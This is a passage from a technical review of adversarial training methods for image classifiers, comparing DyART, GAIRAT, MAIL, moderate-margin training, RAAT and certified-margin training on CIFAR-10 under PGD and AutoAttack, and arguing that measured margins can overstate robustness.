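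Xu and colleagues compared the methods on one architecture under AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD, FAB, and a random search that uses no gradients. The last column counts any margin above 16/255 as 16/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust at 4/255 | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 | Average margin, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% | 8.3/255 |
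| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% | 8.6/255 |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% | 7.3/255 |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% | 8.6/255 |

DyART improved on ordinary adversarial training at every budget tested, with almost the same clean accuracy. But the share of images that were classified correctly with margins within 8/255 fell only from 32.5% to 30.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, clean and robust accuracy both rose by about 1.6 points, so that share stayed at almost 32%. Additional synthetic images raised DyART's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 93.69% and its robust accuracy to 63.89%, but the share was still 29.8%.

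### Which parts of DyART matter

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, added parts of DyART to a simpler method that Elsayed and colleagues proposed in 2018. The simpler method estimates the margin as the logit margin divided by its slope at the image, then trains the network to increase this estimate. Brooks and colleagues used VGG-16, a smaller network, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table shows the version of each method that did best under APGD-CE, an improved form of PGD that maximises cross-entropy.

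| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under APGD-CE | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Simple, after a period of standard training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| The same, with the exponential cost | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Simple, with margins from FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| Simple, with FAB and the soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
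| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

No simple version kept even 1% accuracy under AutoAttack, so these results do not support Brooks and colleagues' conclusion that starting with standard training and using the exponential cost both help robustness. The two additions mostly made mistakes harder for APGD-CE to find.

They suspect that DyART did better because it calculates the margin gradient more accurately, and the effect of rescaling the logits supports this. The simple method treats the slope as a constant when it updates the weights, so doubling every logit seems to double the margin even though the boundary doesn't move. DyART evaluates the gradient at a boundary point, where the logit margin is close to zero, so enlarging the logits barely improves its objective. Very large logits may also have left APGD-CE without a usable gradient, as in Croce and Hein's example, which would explain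 the gap between the last two columns.

DyART made this network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 16 points. The robustness from DyART also depended on the settings. The DyART network with the best clean accuracy, 84.89%, had a robust accuracy of 0.01%.

### More weight for images near the boundary

Instead of changing the budget, some methods change how much each image counts in the average loss. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced one called GAIRAT. Its premise is that even a large network has too little capacity to fit every attacked image, so training should concentrate on the images closest to the boundary. GAIRAT judges closeness by $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps needed to fool the network. Before normalisation, an image's weight is

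$$\omega=\tfrac12\big(1+\tanh(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/T))\big),$$

where $T$ is the maximum number of steps and $\lambda$ a setting. With $\lambda=0$ and $T=10$, an image that the network already misclassifies has a weight of almost 1. An image that takes five steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that takes ten has a weight below 0.0001.

Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021), object that $\kappa$ depends on the path of the attack. In one case, PGD failed to fool the network in 50 steps, but a variant with better step sizes fooled it in about 15, so GAIRAT would have treated a vulnerable image as safe. Their method, MAIL, replaces $\kappa$ with the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class, both measured on the attacked image.

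MAIL-AT, the version that builds on ordinary adversarial training, uses settings that favour confidently misclassified images over images near the boundary. An attacked image exactly on the boundary has a weight of 0.007, while one that the network gets wrong with complete confidence has a weight of 0.99. MAIL-TRADES, the version that builds on TRADES, uses milder settings, which give these images weights of 0.5 and 0.88.

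The table gives their results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 44.90% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 33.35% |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52% | 55.25% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 48.10% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% |

GAIRAT and MAIL-AT beat ordinary adversarial training by about six points under PGD, but under AutoAttack GAIRAT is more than eleven points worse and MAIL-AT is slightly worse. MAIL-TRADES improved on TRADES in this comparison, but in Xu and colleagues' comparison it scored 50.14%, against 54.28% for TRADES.

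Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, had already exposed GAIRAT's weakness with a small change to PGD. They multiplied the logits by 10 while computing the attack, which gives PGD a more useful gradient on this network. GAIRAT's accuracy under attack fell from 54% to 44%. The same change weakened the attack on ordinary adversarial training, whose accuracy rose from 47% to 53%. The paper that introduced GAIRAT acknowledges that the method doesn't resist all attacks equally well.

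Reweighting may fail because it gives too little weight to the easy images. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) compared the logit margins of attacked training images. Under ordinary adversarial training, these margins formed two groups, one close to zero and one well above it. Under GAIRAT, MAIL, MMA and a similar method, they formed a single sharp peak near zero. These methods had reduced the large logit margins of the easy images without increasing those of the difficult ones.

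Logit margins do not reliably compare distances to the decision boundary across networks, but Xu and colleagues' AutoAttack results also suggest that GAIRAT leaves smaller margins than ordinary adversarial training. At every budget from 2/255 to 16/255, fewer images had margins larger than the budget under GAIRAT, even though its clean accuracy was slightly higher.

Kanai and colleagues also analyse a simplified problem in which training moves the logits directly. Under cross-entropy, the logit margin grows like the logarithm of the image's weight times the training time, so a weight ten times as large eventually adds only about 2.3. For images with small logit margins, they therefore switch to the loss

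$$\log(1+e^{-f_y})+\sum_{j\ne y}\log(1+e^{f_j}),$$

under which the logit margin eventually becomes twice as large as under cross-entropy. They report better accuracy under AutoAttack than with adversarial training or the reweighting methods. The theorem alone doesn't predict this, since simply rescaling the logits would also double the logit margin.

### Smaller perturbations for images near the boundary

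Other researchers conclude the opposite, that images near the boundary need weaker attacks. Liang and colleagues argue that strong perturbations move these images among those of other classes, and that training the network to keep their original labels lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the classes cannot actually overlap in this way, because training images of different classes are too far apart to meet even if each moved by 15/255, but the network may still represent the perturbed images similarly.

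Moderate-margin adversarial training leaves misclassified images unperturbed and divides the rest into three groups. In the practical version, it uses an image's highest logit as an easily computed substitute for its margin. The perturbation budget is 5/255 for a highest logit of up to 2, 10/255 for one of up to 6, and 15/255 above that. The method also changes the loss and adds a teacher, a network trained at 6/255 whose logits the new network imitates. Returning to a uniform budget while keeping the other changes reduced robustness, which suggests that the individual budgets contribute to it.

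Raising the budget for the images nearest the boundary from 3/255 to 7/255 increased robust accuracy under PGD only from 55.2% to 55.7%.

To examine this insensitivity, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 8/255. They then picked out the images that the network classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Training on these images with perturbations of 0.8/255, or with none, barely changed the network's robustness, and the 0.8/255 perturbations improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations for all the other correctly classified images made the network much less robust.

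They take this as evidence that full perturbations near the boundary add noise instead of useful patterns. The sizes of the two groups may explain this more simply. In the network that Ding and colleagues trained at 8/255, 17.4% of test images were classified correctly with margins up to 4/255. If these margins were evenly spread, only about 3.5% of test images would be within 0.8/255 of the boundary. Changing how the network trains on so few images would probably have little effect on robustness, wherever they were relative to the boundary.

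The full method, RAAT, gives these images the small perturbation. It also makes two altered copies of each image, such as crops, and attacks both. It then penalizes the network when its prediction for a blend of the attacked copies differs from the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies.

### All the methods under AutoAttack

The next table shows, in percentage points, how each method's results differed from those of ordinary adversarial training in the same study. All figures are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

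| Method | Study | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct, margin within 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | Wang, Liu and colleagues | −1.6 | −11.6 | +9.9 |
| GAIRAT | Xu and colleagues | +0.9 | −15.0 | +16.0 |
| MAIL-AT | Wang, Liu and colleagues | −0.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| MMA | Xu and colleagues | −2.4 | −9.2 | +6.8 |
| DyART | Xu and colleagues | −0.1 | +1.5 | −1.6 |
| Moderate-margin | Liang and colleagues | +1.8 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
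| RAAT | Wang, Ye and colleagues | +0.8 | +1.2 | −0.4 |

Smaller perturbations did better than larger weights in these comparisons, but their advantage over ordinary adversarial training is small. Moderate-margin training and RAAT also include other changes that could explain this advantage. Liang and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its robustness on the test set, which may inflate the scores slightly.

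None of the methods that improved robust accuracy changed the last column by more than 1.6 points. In the same studies, ordinary adversarial training leaves 32% to 36% of images in that group. If the uniform budget were the main cause of small margins on test images, fitting the budget to each image should have helped more. A better method might still do so, since all of these rely on rough estimates of the margins.

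MMA shows how much depends on those estimates. It appeared to have larger average margins than ordinary adversarial training under PGD attacks, but Xu and colleagues' MMA network had smaller ones under AutoAttack. These were different networks, but AutoAttack also lowered the robust accuracy of Ding and colleagues' own MMA-32 by nearly six points. Ding and colleagues had checked for this kind of problem by running a gradient-free attack on 100 test images, and it found no mistakes that PGD had missed.

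Larger measured margins are weak evidence of robustness when training and testing use similar attacks, because training can increase the measured margin by making mistakes harder for that kind of attack to find.

### Training on proved margins

Certificates avoid this problem because they give lower bounds on margins without an attack. Kanai and colleagues state a version of the Lipschitz bound with a separate constant $L_k$ for the logit of each class. The l-infinity margin is at least

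$$\min_{k\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_k(x)}{L_y+L_k}.$$

With a logit margin of 2 and all the constants equal to 30, the guaranteed margin is 2/60, or 8.5/255.

The EMMA loss of Hu and colleagues (2023) uses this bound during training to fit the radius to each example. If the constants are valid, no later attack can find a mistake within the proved distance.

However, a proved margin can grow without the boundary moving. If training lowers the constants from 30 to 20 by reducing the slope somewhere far from the image, the bound in this example rises from 8.5/255 to 12.75/255, even if the true margin stays the same.
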